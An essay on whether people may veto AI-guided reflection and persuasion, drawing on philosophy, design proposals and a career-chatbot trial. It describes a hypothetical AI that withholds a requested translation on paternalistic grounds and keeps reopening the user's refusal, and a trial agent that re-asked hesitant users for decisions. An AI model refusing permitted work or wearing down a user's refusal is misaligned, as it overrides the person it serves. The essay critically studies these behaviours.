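# The right to refuse AI-guided reflection and persuasion

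## What AI-guided reflection is and what a person might refuse

In AI-guided reflection, an AI uses questions, summaries, arguments or exercises to help a person examine what they want. Chatbots already do some of this when people bring them personal decisions, and researchers have outlined tools that would do much more. Some people will not want this help. A persuasion veto would let a person stop an AI's attempts to make them reflect or change their mind, without having to give a reason or lose anything by doing so. Whether people should have this power is a newer question than whether AI systems may deceive them.

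Suppose a woman has inherited her grandmother's letters, in a language she reads badly, and asks an AI to translate them. The AI could do this in minutes but declines, because it judges that on reflection she would value having done the work herself. It expects that her command of the language would improve and that she would know the letters more closely than if she read a ready-made translation. She says she still wants the translation, and when the AI offers to help her think it through, she refuses.

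The AI has set what she says she wants against her idealized preferences, meaning what she would want if she were better informed and had reflected more or better. Nobody, including the woman, can observe these preferences directly, so the AI has to estimate them. AI companies already rely on estimates of this kind. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, describes acceptable reliance on the AI as reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". The example it gives favours the woman, since someone who asks for a piece of code might not want a lesson in writing it. But Anthropic makes an exception where the person has expressed a wish to improve, or where Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. An AI that declined to translate the letters would presumably appeal to that exception.

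Offering reflection instead of what someone requested is also a real design choice. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that when someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT should ask questions and weigh pros and cons with them instead of answering. That is easier to defend than the letters example, because a chatbot has no special knowledge of whether a couple should part, whereas the AI in that example has the skill the woman asked for and is withholding it.

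### Five things she might refuse

Her second refusal could cover any of five things, and she might accept some of them while rejecting others.

She might refuse information. The AI could tell her that the work would take about forty evenings, or that a quick translation will flatten her grandmother's dialect. Both facts bear on her choice, but she may not want them. People also turn down more serious facts. Anthropic describes a person with a difficult diagnosis who wants to explore it without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed, and suggests that Claude gently get a sense of what the person wants to know. That may well mean asking, so a person who declines facts may still get a question.

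A person might also refuse open questions. "What would you like to have when the letters are finished?" turns her attention to a subject the AI picked, even though it asserts nothing and pushes no conclusion. *Reflective Agency* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes design principles for AI journaling tools, and the first is that the user must remain the one who starts the reflection. It cites a 2023 study by Angenius and Ghajargar in which people often found unsolicited AI prompts intrusive while they were writing in a journal. Those people had already sat down to reflect, so someone who only wanted some letters translated would probably be even less patient, though a journaling study can't establish that.

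The AI can also argue for a conclusion it has reached. It might remind her that she once spoke of wanting to read her grandmother's writing in the original language. Some people will prefer an argument to a string of questions because they can see where it is heading and know what they would be agreeing to.

Repeated requests to reconsider need their own entry because each request may be unobjectionable by itself. "Are you sure?" is short, polite and possibly kind, and a person may be glad to hear it once but object to hearing it repeatedly. Asked enough times, it might overturn almost any refusal.

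The last of the five is silent modelling, in which the AI says nothing to her but keeps estimating her idealized preferences, possibly without her ever knowing. Such an estimate led the AI to decline the translation, so a veto on communication alone would not remove the source of her trouble. She can't sensibly refuse all modelling, because an assistant has to guess what a request means before it can carry it out. (Anthropic asks Claude to read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", which already requires some model of the user.) But she can object to the AI estimating what she would want after reflection she has not done, and then setting that estimate against what she has told it. A persuasion veto, as defined above, stops the AI from using facts, questions, arguments or repeated requests to persuade her. It doesn't cover the estimate, which would need a separate rule.

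### Why a ban on manipulation leaves her question open

Persuasion is communication intended to change what someone believes, wants or decides. Rational persuasion uses only accurate facts and sound reasons. Manipulation influences people by deceiving them or exploiting their biases or weaknesses.

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, draw much the same line but adapt it to machines. They define output as persuasive if it is likely to convince the user, so nobody has to settle whether a language model intends anything. To count as manipulative, the output must also be likely to subvert or degrade the user's decision-making.

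Other accounts define manipulation differently. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines it as hidden influence, in which someone covertly steers a person's decision by targeting weak points in how that person decides. Suppose the AI openly tells the woman that her grandmother would have been hurt to see a machine read her letters. On El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, this could well be manipulative. Susser and colleagues would call it at most a failed attempt, because she can see what the AI is doing and allow for it. They also report a rival view, on which manipulation is pressure that penalizes a person for not complying but stops short of coercion. On that view, an AI that agreed to translate the letters only after a session of reflection would be manipulating her, even if it was truthful throughout the session.

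If an AI tells the truth, gives its actual reasons, conceals nothing and doesn't penalize refusal, it isn't manipulating anyone on any of these accounts, so a ban on manipulation would let it continue indefinitely. The literature mostly approves of this kind of persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, who describes the standard view in her field as holding that rational persuasion "is always permissible" because it treats people as agents who can weigh reasons. Susser and colleagues call it "almost always acceptable". Anthropic also lets Claude change people's minds with evidence and well-reasoned arguments.

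These judgments concern whether a speaker does wrong by offering someone a reason. They don't settle what the speaker owes a listener who has asked not to hear it. A colleague who makes a fair case for a pension plan does nothing wrong, but he may do wrong if he follows you to your car to continue after you have asked him to stop. The judgments apply even less well to open questions. If the AI asks a question in the hope of changing someone's mind, that is persuasion by the definition above. Yet the question deceives nobody and need not exploit any weakness, and it isn't rational persuasion either, because it supplies neither facts nor reasons.

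A veto would also be easier to use than a ban on manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation "is hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about his body in the same conversation. Under a ban, someone would have to sort such remarks afterwards, and the woman would have to show which of the AI's sentences had exploited a weakness. With a veto, she would only have to tell the AI to stop. But a veto shuts out good reasons along with bad ones, so people who care about informed choice have grounds to resist it.

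### Tools that wait and tools that intervene

The woman's AI is hypothetical, but designers have described similar tools in some detail. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (January 2026), a self-described rough research note, describes five possible technologies that would help people make decisions they endorse. Two of them bear directly on her case.

"Reflection scaffolding" is an AI coach that would draw on the user's journals, voice notes and calendar, and build a "psychological map" of the user that stays encrypted on their device. It could optionally use video to read emotional reactions. It would let the user do most of the talking and keep most of its thinking out of sight, but would ask a question, repeat something back, or push back when it guesses this might help. The user and the system would agree beforehand on the kind of support the user wants. Forethought's stated goal is for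 people to see clearly and make decisions they will endorse later, without the AI telling them what to do.

"Guardian angels" would run all the time on top of mail, chat, documents and phone. The system would look for signs that a person is tired, hurried, or about to do something risky, wasteful, unkind or out of line with their stated values. It would then choose from a graded list of responses: do nothing, show a subtle visual cue, ask gentle questions, or give an explicit warning with a detailed analysis. Optionally, it could also flag the issue to a trusted third party. As one starting project, Forethought suggests a guard against heated emails, which would propose a calmer rewrite or a delay before sending.

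Forethought distinguishes angels on the shoulder from "angels-in-the-pocket", which do nothing until the user invokes them. Reflection tools that wait to be invoked might answer the woman's problem, but only if the distinction applies to each function of a product. One assistant can wait for instructions about letters while acting on its own initiative about its user's values. The woman invoked her AI to translate, and it began to intervene in how she was choosing. By the standard of Kim and colleagues, the reflection it offered her did not start with her.

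A very mild form of AI-guided reflection is already in use. In August 2025 OpenAI began showing ChatGPT users unprompted reminders to take a break during long sessions. The sample pop-up has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", and neither label offers to stop the reminders. This shows that a company can release such a tool without giving users an on-screen option to refuse it.

Forethought sees some of the danger. It warns of close relatives of these tools, "fallen angels", that would constrain or manipulate people's choices, and it grants that guardian angels could seem overly paternalistic. It treats the second worry partly as a matter of framing, and suggests that people might respond better to "catching silly mistakes" than to "enhancing human judgement". It also observes that some of the people who would gain most from reflection scaffolding may be among the least likely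 to adopt it, because a person has to feel open to change before they begin. This may well be true, but a designer or an AI could use it against anybody who declines, by treating the refusal as a symptom of the closed mind that the tool exists to help.

Consent is a better way to tell welcome guidance from unwelcome. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), who include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI systems to actively support human flourishing. In *Positive Alignment*, they distinguish "consented guidance", in which the user authorizes the system to bring her immediate actions into line with her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else defines or enforces those goals for her. The woman gave no such authorization. A harder case would be a user who switched on a guardian angel in January and tells it to be quiet in March, because both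 the authorization and the refusal are hers.

Silent modelling also has advocates. A proposal with a confusingly similar name, *Guardian Angels* (mid-2026), describes a "digital twin", a language model trained to emulate a single user's personality, values and preferences. The twin would learn partly by asking the user for corrections, and would screen messages and direct other AI agents on the user's behalf. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that people's desires conflict, and asked how much authority the twin should have when it proposes a direction in life that seems more meaningful than the user's present one. Another participant suggested that users could customize their twins, that the model could be refined with the user's knowledge and cooperation, or that companies selling twins could build in firm limits, but conceded that these ideas would almost surely not solve every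 problem.

### The right in terms of claim, power and immunity

The word "right" covers several relations, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in the early twentieth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rights* (2005, substantially revised 2025) explains them with everyday examples.

A claim is a right to something that someone else owes you. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer has a duty to pay her. A power is the ability to change what people owe one another. A man who invites his neighbour into the house uses a power, because the invitation ends the neighbour's duty to keep off the property. An immunity is protection from other people's powers. A professor has an immunity if her university cannot fire her for publishing unpopular views.

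Hohfeld's fourth category is the privilege, which is the absence of a duty. The woman already has this, since she has no duty to listen to the AI and can close the window whenever she likes. But if she closes it, she loses the assistant as well as the lecture, so a privilege gives her less than she is asking for.

The right she wants has several parts. Before she objects, the AI is free to offer facts, questions and arguments. When she tells it to stop, she exercises a power and gains a claim that the AI no longer try to make her reflect or change her mind about the letters. (Whether software can owe anyone a duty is disputable, but the company that runs it certainly can.) She also has a claim that the company not give her worse service for using this veto. Finally, she has an immunity, because neither the AI nor the company can cancel these claims on her behalf, and only she can lift the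 veto.

The immunity matters more here than it would between two people, because an AI with a model of her idealized preferences always has a ground for cancelling her claim. It can infer that a better-informed version of her would want to hear the argument, and treat that imagined consent as real. Without the immunity, the AI could cancel her claim whenever it drew this inference.

Owning a computer has a similar structure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account. Other people have a duty not to use your computer, you can lend or sell it, and they cannot give it away for you. Each part has limits, for example when the computer becomes evidence in a criminal case, and a persuasion veto would have limits too. Hohfeld's terms also leave open whether anyone ought to have the right they describe. Your city council has no power to award you a pension, so you technically have an immunity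 against receiving one, but the encyclopedia remarks that it would be odd to call that a right.

### Refusing the persuasion and refusing the outcome

The AI recommends that the woman translate the letters herself. She can refuse to hear the case for this and still translate them next winter, for reasons of her own. Or she can listen with interest and turn the recommendation down. Her veto covers only the conversation, so she remains free to translate the letters or not.

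The veto doesn't entitle her to the translation, either. An AI that respected her veto might translate the letters, or it might decline again without saying more. Which it should do depends on what an assistant owes its user, and a person could support the veto while holding either view. When a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Anthropic says Claude can voice its concerns and should then attempt the fix the user asked for. But if the AI would have translated the letters after a session of reflection, it must not withhold the translation because she skipped the session, since she would then lose something by refusing.

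*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) gives a reason to keep the two separate. Economists often judge how well off people are by whether they get what they prefer, and the paper argues that this becomes unreliable once AI systems help form those preferences. It therefore holds that being able to refuse, to exit and to revise one's ends matters alongside the outcome a person appears to want. Suppose the AI persuades the woman in an evening. She starts on the letters, enjoys the work and says afterwards that she is glad. She now has what she wants, but the AI helped form that want, so her gladness alone doesn't show that the AI was entitled to keep talking after she had asked it to stop.

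## How further deliberation can overturn any refusal

Suppose the AI that declined to translate the grandmother's letters has no rule for when to give up. Even if it never lies to the woman or threatens her, it can wear down her refusal by treating each no as a reason for another conversation.

### The loop

The exchange starts with the woman's refusal to do the work herself. Because this doesn't match the AI's estimate of her idealized preferences, the AI concludes that she hasn't thought about it properly. That may be a fair guess, since people do make such choices in a hurry. So it offers to help her reflect, and she declines. The AI's explanation of the first refusal seems to fit this one even better, because her unwillingness to examine the choice suggests that she hasn't examined it. The AI becomes more confident that she is being unreflective, and so has more reason to offer reflection.

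Accepting the offer wouldn't necessarily free her from further deliberation. If she sits through the session and still wants the translation, the AI can conclude that the session was too short, that she was defensive, or that it asked the wrong questions.

She can end the questioning by saying yes. If she says "fine, I'll do it myself", the AI has the answer it predicted and stops. It doesn't ask whether she was tired, whether she agreed just to end the conversation, or whether she would say the same tomorrow. It would also have accepted a yes at the very start, given without any reflection. The AI examines the quality of her thinking only when her answer differs from its prediction.

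Even if its designers mean no harm, an AI will keep reopening a person's refusal if it ends deliberation only when the person agrees with its estimate.

### What repeated asking does to a yes

Suppose, for illustration, that the woman has a 10% chance of giving way in each round of reflection, independent of the other rounds. The chance that she holds out for n rounds is 0.9ⁿ, so the chance that she has given way by then is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 65% after ten rounds and 88% after twenty. A lower chance per round only delays the result. At 1%, she is more likely than not to have given way after 69 rounds. Most friends wouldn't attempt that many, but software can easily run them.

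One person would not endorse translating the letters herself, even after fair reflection with good information and no pressure, and she has a 10% chance of giving way in each round. Another would endorse it after such reflection, and her chance is 30% because the AI's arguments connect with something she cares about. The AI has to infer from the answers which of them it is talking to.

| Rounds | Has given way, would not endorse | Has given way, would endorse | A yes favours "would endorse" by | Unbroken refusal favours "would not endorse" by |
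|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 3 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 2 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 1.5 to 1 | 12 to 1 |
| 20 | 88% | 99.9% | 1.14 to 1 | 152 to 1 |

A yes is good evidence that a person would endorse the change after one round, but weak evidence after twenty, because almost everybody has said yes by then. If the AI began by thinking the person equally likely to endorse the change or not, a yes in a single round should raise its confidence that they would endorse it to 75%. A yes at some point in twenty rounds should raise it only to 53%.

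Those ratios are for an observer who knows only that a yes came at some point. The AI also has a record of when it came, and a late yes is weaker evidence that the person would endorse the change. Someone who has refused for nine rounds probably would not endorse it, so a first yes in the tenth round favours "would not endorse" by about 3 to 1. On these numbers, a first yes counts against endorsement from the sixth round onward.

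The loop is hardest to defend in the last column of the table. Ten refusals in a row are strong evidence that fair reflection wouldn't change the woman's answer, yet the AI counts each one as evidence that she hasn't reflected. The AI could object that these weren't real rounds because she refused to hear the arguments. Her refusals would then be weaker evidence of what she would decide after fair reflection, but they still wouldn't show that she had thought badly, because she may have settled the matter years ago.

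The model leaves out how rounds affect one another. People get tired or feel they should be polite, which makes them more likely to give way, but they also get annoyed and more determined to refuse. If the woman's chance of giving way halved after every refusal, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, her total chance would never exceed about 19%, however many times the AI asked. The loop therefore overturns "any" refusal only if the chance of giving way doesn't fade too quickly. The model also ignores people who leave, an AI that learns which arguments work on a particular person, and the possibility that the conversation changes what she would endorse. Only experiments on repeated asking can show which of these effects matters most.

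### Acting for someone's "real" self

Political philosophers worried about this pattern long before chatbots existed. In his 1958 Oxford lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin traced how the wish to be one's own master can turn into an excuse for controlling other people. In his account, people are familiar with the experience of one part of themselves holding another in check. Thinkers then call the controlling part the "real" or "higher" self and treat the rest as impulse. Somebody else can then claim to know what the real self wants and ignore what the person says.

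Berlin separated two claims that are easily confused. The first is that a ruler knows better than a man what is good for him. This may be true, and Berlin even accepted that coercing people is sometimes justifiable for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue if they were more enlightened. The second is that the man has already chosen the ruler's goal, because his real self wills it whether he knows it or not. Berlin called this second claim a "monstrous impersonation" because it presents what a man would choose if he were different as what he does choose.

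So Berlin objected mainly to relabelling control as freedom. In a 1962 television interview, reproduced in an introduction to *Two Concepts of Liberty* on his literary trust's website, he accepted that there are adequate reasons for controlling people, but added that "curtailing freedom isn't the same as freedom". By that standard, the AI could tell the woman that it won't translate the letters because she would be better off doing the work herself. She would know it had overruled her, and could complain or go elsewhere. But it would be impersonating her if it said that she really wants to translate them herself.

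Berlin had states and mass movements in mind, and an AI that only talks can't imprison anyone. But the loop leaves less evidence than the coercion he described. A ruler who coerces someone in the name of their real self still faces that person's protests, while the loop ends with the person's agreement. Once the woman says yes, her answer matches the AI's estimate, and an outsider who sees only the result can't tell whether the AI discovered her preference or produced it.

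Berlin also noticed that the same trick works on the freedom to be left alone, if others must leave alone only a person's "real" self. An AI could claim to fully respect a person's veto over persuasion while maintaining that her real self has never used it.

### Who decides when reflection is finished

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) is the best-known proposal for having an AI act on idealized preferences. He wanted a future superintelligent AI to do what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together, to the extent that those wishes agree. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for wouldn't help him.

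Yudkowsky also had a rough measure of how far such an estimate strays from the person. At a short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained it, as Fred would about the boxes. At a medium distance, the person would agree only after a long education and a lot of argument. At a long distance, the person couldn't understand it at all. If the woman refuses and still disagrees after the AI has explained its reasons, its estimate wasn't a short-distance one, and the AI should rely on it less.

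Yudkowsky thought that between friends, Fred saying "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" should settle the matter, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of interfering. He did not extend this rule to genies, his stand-in for very powerful AI. If a genie warned Fred that his wish was dangerous and then granted it on his orders, Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between that and shooting him. An AI could cite this passage against the woman, but it fits her case poorly because Fred's wish would kill him and hers would only get some letters translated. The example also supports refusing a deadly order, not arguing until the person withdraws it.

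Yudkowsky didn't want his system to argue with people. He guessed that they would be worse off if it did, or even if it displayed its reasoning, and he asked for a system that would "shut up and help". He wrote that anyone who disagreed with it had no obligation to move towards its view. This would spare the woman the lecture, but the system would still act on an estimate of her wishes that she had never approved.

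A questioner suggested to Yudkowsky that most people might come to share a rare person's vision once they were wise enough. Yudkowsky answered that the system can learn what "wiser" means only from people's own judgments of wisdom. It can't ask what a wiser person would mean by the word, because it would need the definition before it could identify such a person. Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, lists circularity and indeterminacy among the problems for the view that people should value whatever their idealized selves would value. He concludes that, without strong empirical assumptions, the view is ill-suited to provide an authoritative standard.

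The AI with the letters faces a practical version of this problem when it has to decide whether the woman has reflected enough. She has already told it that she is finished, so by her own standard she has. If the AI uses its own standard instead, it ends up with its own idea of her best self.

Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticized the point at which moral reflection stops in *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015). He considers someone who keeps revising her moral views until they are consistent and she no longer wants to change them. This means that "the morality judges itself", and her original values play no part in deciding whether the result is good. Mistakes along the way tend to end the process too early. If she is trying to reconcile the preservation of cultures with individual freedom, she can make the problem much easier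 by dropping one of the two, and Armstrong thinks the value she drops is unlikely to return.

The loop has a cruder form of this weakness. It stops when the woman agrees with the AI's estimate, so her original view no longer counts once she gives it up. She could agree because she was tired one evening, and nothing in the process would return her to her original view.

A series of changes can end badly even if the person approves of each one. In *Mahatma Armstrong: CEVed to death*, Armstrong imagines wanting to be somewhat more altruistic. His improved self extends the concern to animals, later selves extend it to all living things and then to everything, and the seventh self decides to destroy all life, partly because animals damage valuable rocks. The first self would reject the last, even though each self chose the next. Armstrong claims only that this could happen, and concludes that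 he would want his initial values "to dominate when there is a large conflict".

Asking whether the person is content at the end doesn't help, because more than one ending could leave them content. In *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, Yudkowsky (2016) describes self-modifying AIs that could have either of two properties and would want to keep whichever one they had. People can be in a similar position. The woman may be glad if she spends forty evenings on the letters, and just as glad if she reads a translation in an afternoon and spends those evenings with her children. The AI can't use her approval in either case to determine which life it should have steered her towards.

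Deliberation may have no endpoint. In the discussion under *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Kaj Sotala argued that values keep changing as people and societies adapt to their surroundings. He suggested asking what people would want the process to look like instead of where it should finish. For a conversation with an AI, this means deciding who can stop it and when.

### The case for asking again

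A defender of persistence can accept most of this and still hold that good reasons are worth repeating. People mishear, get distracted, or need time to take a point in. A good doctor would mention a patient's smoking more than once. The model gives this argument some support. If the AI stops after one round, 70% of the people who would endorse the change never agree to it, but after ten rounds nearly all of them have agreed.

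But those rounds also persuade people who would not endorse the change. Suppose the AI talks to 100 people who would endorse it and 100 who would not. The first round persuades 30 of the first group and 10 of the second. The next nine rounds add about 67 and 55. Rounds eleven to twenty add only 3 more from the first group but 23 from the second. Most of the benefit comes early, and in the later rounds the AI mainly wears down people whose first answer was sound.

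The defender might add that if people who start with different views keep arriving at the same one after enough thought, perhaps that view is correct. Commenters on Armstrong's post disagreed about this. One suggested that a process with only a few endpoints shapes the outcome more than people's initial values do. Another replied, half joking, that objective morality might exist. A third saw nothing suspicious in a process with far fewer good endpoints than starting points.

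I think the answer depends on whether the process could have ended somewhere else.

When mathematicians check a proof, their agreement is evidence that the proof is good, because a flaw would keep them from agreeing. In the deliberation loop, the AI stops only when people reach its estimate, so everyone who converges would converge on that estimate even if it were wrong.

The defence is much stronger when the AI has something new to report. Suppose it notices that one letter mentions a house the family may still own. The woman couldn't have considered this when she refused, and she might well want to know. If she changes her answer when the AI has nothing new to report, she may have finally taken the point in, but she may equally be tired or trying to be polite. An AI can also rephrase the same point forever, so rewording it shouldn't count as giving a new reason.

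### Three ways to stop

The simplest rule is to treat a refusal as final. The AI stops when the woman says no, and doesn't return to the subject unless she does. She decides when reflection is finished, and nobody has to judge her thinking. This goes further than Yudkowsky's rule for friends, because Fred has at least heard the argument he rejects, while a persuasion veto would let her refuse an argument before hearing it.

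Treating a refusal as final harms people who refuse in haste and would have welcomed a second attempt. It may also give earlier views too much control. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should "have a veto over the future", and pointed out that even most abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Similarly, a commenter on Armstrong's post objected that a profoundly racist person would never accept a less racist version of his values. These are good objections to freezing anyone's values, but a final refusal binds only the AI. The woman can still change her mind, talk to her sister, or come back and ask the AI for its reasons.

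A designer could instead give the AI a fixed budget of attempts. In the model, 27% of the people who would not endorse the change give way within three attempts, compared with 66% of those who would, so a yes is still evidence that the person would endorse it, by a ratio of 2.4 to 1. Yudkowsky also proposed a limit of about three tries, for programmers who disliked what their system extrapolated. He would let them shut it down and try another design, but not adjust the result: "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He called it gerrymandering to flip through designs for one that suited them. The commenter who raised the case of the racist also proposed a cap, of two or three steps between a person and her idealized self. Neither argued much for the exact figure, and Yudkowsky simply called three traditional.

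A budget of persuasion attempts is hard to count because someone has to decide whether a gentle question uses up an attempt, and whether the count resets each week or in a different app. Ten assistants with three attempts each have thirty in total, which in the model is enough to persuade 96% of the people who would not endorse the change. Even a single assistant that uses all three attempts makes a person who meant their first refusal repeat it twice.

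The remaining rule is that the AI must put equal effort into defending the person's original view. In each round it argues against whatever she currently thinks, even after she says yes. Suppose that in each round, people who don't hold the view they would endorse have a 30% chance of moving to it, and people who do hold it have a 10% chance of moving away. After many rounds, about 75% of those who would endorse the change say yes, compared with about 25% of those who would not. A yes is three times as likely from someone who would endorse the change however many rounds there have been, so persistence no longer weakens it as evidence.

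This is harder to do than to calculate. An AI that is convinced she should translate the letters may argue the other side weakly, and she might not notice. A related difficulty came up in the comments on Armstrong's post, where one commenter proposed a simulated argument between a person's first and last selves. Another asked what would happen if the last self considered hypnosis a legitimate way to convince people. The proposer then ruled out any method that either self would see as brainwashing if it had all the facts, but a critic replied that working out which facts matter morally is a big part of the original problem.

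Equal effort also has no natural end, so it needs a set limit or a refusal that counts as final. For someone who has asked to be left alone, it means more of the conversation she was trying to avoid. It makes more sense once she has agreed to talk, because the AI can then check whether she still agrees after hearing a serious argument for refusing.

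## What happens when an AI asks again after a person declines

The repeated-asking model may overestimate or underestimate how readily real people give in. The closest evidence comes from a trial in which a chatbot helped young adults think about their careers. The researchers kept every message, so they could see what the chatbot did when someone wouldn't choose.

### The career-reflection trial

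Serena Soh of Stanford University and colleagues randomly assigned young adults to one of two versions of a four-day career-reflection programme. One group talked to an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The other answered nearly the same questions in a written survey. On the first day, participants identified a career goal. Over the next three days, they picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, planned three concrete steps, and imagined their future selves and the people who would support them. They filled in questionnaires about their career identity before the programme, just after it and a month later.

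The team ran the trial twice in 2025, first with 165 university and community-college students and then with a national online sample matched to the US census, of whom 224 finished. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) reports the results and analyses all 17,930 turns of conversation from both studies. The paper came out in September 2026, ahead of a 2027 conference. All four of the trial's authors also worked on the paper, so its analysis isn't an independent check.

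In the larger study, people who had talked to the agent ended up slightly less committed to their plans and slightly more doubtful than people who had written alone. They were also more flexible about their careers, and a month later they were exploring more widely.

| Outcome | Agent group compared with writing group (β) |
|---|---|
| Exploring a career in depth | −.08 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | −.07 |
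| Making career commitments | −.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −.05 |
| Sense that life has purpose and meaning | −.08 |
| Career doubt | +.04 |
| Career flexibility | +.06 |
| Exploring a range of careers, one month later | +.13 |

β is a standardized coefficient. Zero means no difference, and values below about .1 usually count as small, so all but one of these effects are small. The differences reached statistical significance only in the larger study, and Soh and colleagues had not preregistered career doubt as an outcome.

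It isn't obvious which group did better. The programme aimed to help people explore careers and commit to one, so lower commitment counts against the agent. But a 22-year-old who keeps her options open for another month hasn't necessarily made a mistake, and Soh and colleagues did not say whether the extra flexibility and exploration were good or bad. It is harder to see the weaker sense of purpose as harmless.

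### What the agent did when people wouldn't choose

Nepal and colleagues searched the transcripts for decision demands, turns in which the agent asked a person to settle on one goal, obstacle, strategy or step. Two people coded a sample of 200 turns. The researchers checked language models against these coders, then used the models to label the full set. Agreement on decision demands was good between the two coders and between the coders and the model.

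In the larger study, participants answered 1,145 demands for a decision. About 175 of the answers (15.3%) weren't decisions. Some people combined the options, and others said they didn't know. The agent almost always asked again. After that, 55% of these exchanges ended in a commitment, and about one in nine ended with the person describing obstacles or frustration.

In one exchange, the agent asked whether reaching out for advice or applying broadly would work best for getting a better-paid job. The participant said a combination of both. The agent agreed that combining them could create more opportunities, then asked which one the participant would realistically try first. The participant guessed reaching out, maybe the following week. "Both" was a sensible answer, since a job-seeker can do both, but the agent's script required a single choice.

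The coding also covered how firmly people worded their positions, on a scale from 1 to 5. A 3 is a conditional commitment, such as choosing accounting if the classes go well, and a 5 is a plain statement of intent. Commitments that followed a second request averaged 3.82, which is still firmer than a conditional commitment but is the lowest average in the corpus, about half a point below the others. Decisions that the agent asked for averaged 4.31 overall, and decisions that people volunteered averaged 4.35, so asking once does not seem to have made people less firm.

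The extra doubt appeared only in the questionnaire after the session. During the conversations, the average rating rose from 4.11 in the first turn to 4.32 in the last. An AI that judged its work by how a conversation ended would have counted most of these sessions as successes. Some participants noticed the repetition, and one wrote that the bot "would just rephrase their questions rather than asking new things".

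### Whether the asking caused the doubt

Among the 107 participants in the larger study with complete data, those who received more decision demands reported more career doubt at the end, adjusting for age, gender and doubt at the start (β = .25, 95% confidence interval .14 to .36). Nepal and colleagues ran 32 tests of this kind, and only this result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The association also held when they adjusted for time spent and messages written, but β fell to .13 when they left out the planning day, which had the most demands.

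But the study didn't randomize the demands. The agent asked again when people hesitated, so hesitant people received more demands and might have ended up more doubtful anyway. Adjusting for initial doubt only partly corrects for this, because someone can feel sure about nursing on the first day and lose confidence on the third, when she has to name three steps with deadlines. In the smaller student study, the association ran in the same direction but was far from significant (β = .10, p = .40, n = 51). The agent in that study made fewer than half as many demands per person, so the study wasn't a close replication.

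The weakly worded commitments have the same problem. A person who answers "I'm not sure" will probably word any later commitment cautiously, whether or not the agent asks again. Nepal and colleagues write that asking a second time produced weaker commitments "than waiting", but testing this would require a comparison group of hesitant people whom the agent left alone, and their transcripts include very few.

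In the audit's two main findings, the total number of demands for a decision predicted doubt, but the number of demands repeated after a refusal did not reliably do so by itself (β = .12, not significant). This makes the audit harder to cite against asking again, because repeated demands come closest to overriding a refusal. However, there were only about 175 repeated demands across 122 people, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

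Contrary to two other predictions by Nepal and colleagues, people who faced more demands did not keep more careers open or feel more torn by other people's advice. Nothing the agent did predicted how people were faring a month later. The demands can't explain why the agent group was less committed, since people who received more of them reported, if anything, slightly more commitment. The researchers suspect that the rest of the gap comes from something all conversations with the agent had in common, such as having to answer to somebody.

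All of this concerns only GPT-4o as it ran in 2025, and only one subject. Newer models may press people more or less, and finding out would require auditing their transcripts.

### Declining to choose and refusing to reflect

The trial's participants had signed up for four days of reflection, and when they said "both" or "I don't know" they were declining to settle a question while still taking part. The woman who wants her grandmother's letters translated declines the whole conversation. She might mind a second request more than the participants did because she never asked for the first, or she might leave.

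The agent had no particular career in mind for anyone, so a decision demand isn't necessarily persuasion towards a given outcome. In practice, the distinction was unclear. About 45% of the demands came with praise in the same turn, which Nepal and colleagues describe as endorsing an option while asking the person to select it. Asking again after someone has said "both" also pushes her towards a different answer.

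The agent pressed people largely because it was instructed to. In each activity, it was told to obtain a decision. The designers had scripted a reply for people who asked to stop early, and the agent used it in the few cases where it applied. They had not scripted one for "I'm not sure", so in the larger study the agent followed its general instruction to ask one or two follow-up questions on each topic.

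Nepal and colleagues recommend that an agent ask for a decision only once. If the person replies with a mixture of the options, says she isn't sure or says she wants to decide later, the agent should count that as her answer. It shouldn't praise an option in the same turn that it asks her to choose. A written summary at the end of the session can combine her choices into a plan if needed. Software could check each of the agent's replies against these rules before sending it. The trial's agent had mostly failed to follow vaguer instructions. For example, it challenged people in only 1.2% of its turns, although the designers had told it to ask gently challenging questions.

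This is good advice even though there is little evidence for it. If repeated demands cause doubt, the rule prevents some of it, and if they don't, the person can still decide whenever she likes. The rule does disadvantage people who would have welcomed a push. More than half of those who first declined did commit when the agent asked again, and some of them may have been better off for it. But the written survey asked about each decision once and accepted whatever people wrote, and its users ended up slightly more committed than the agent's users.

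### Feeling answerable to an AI

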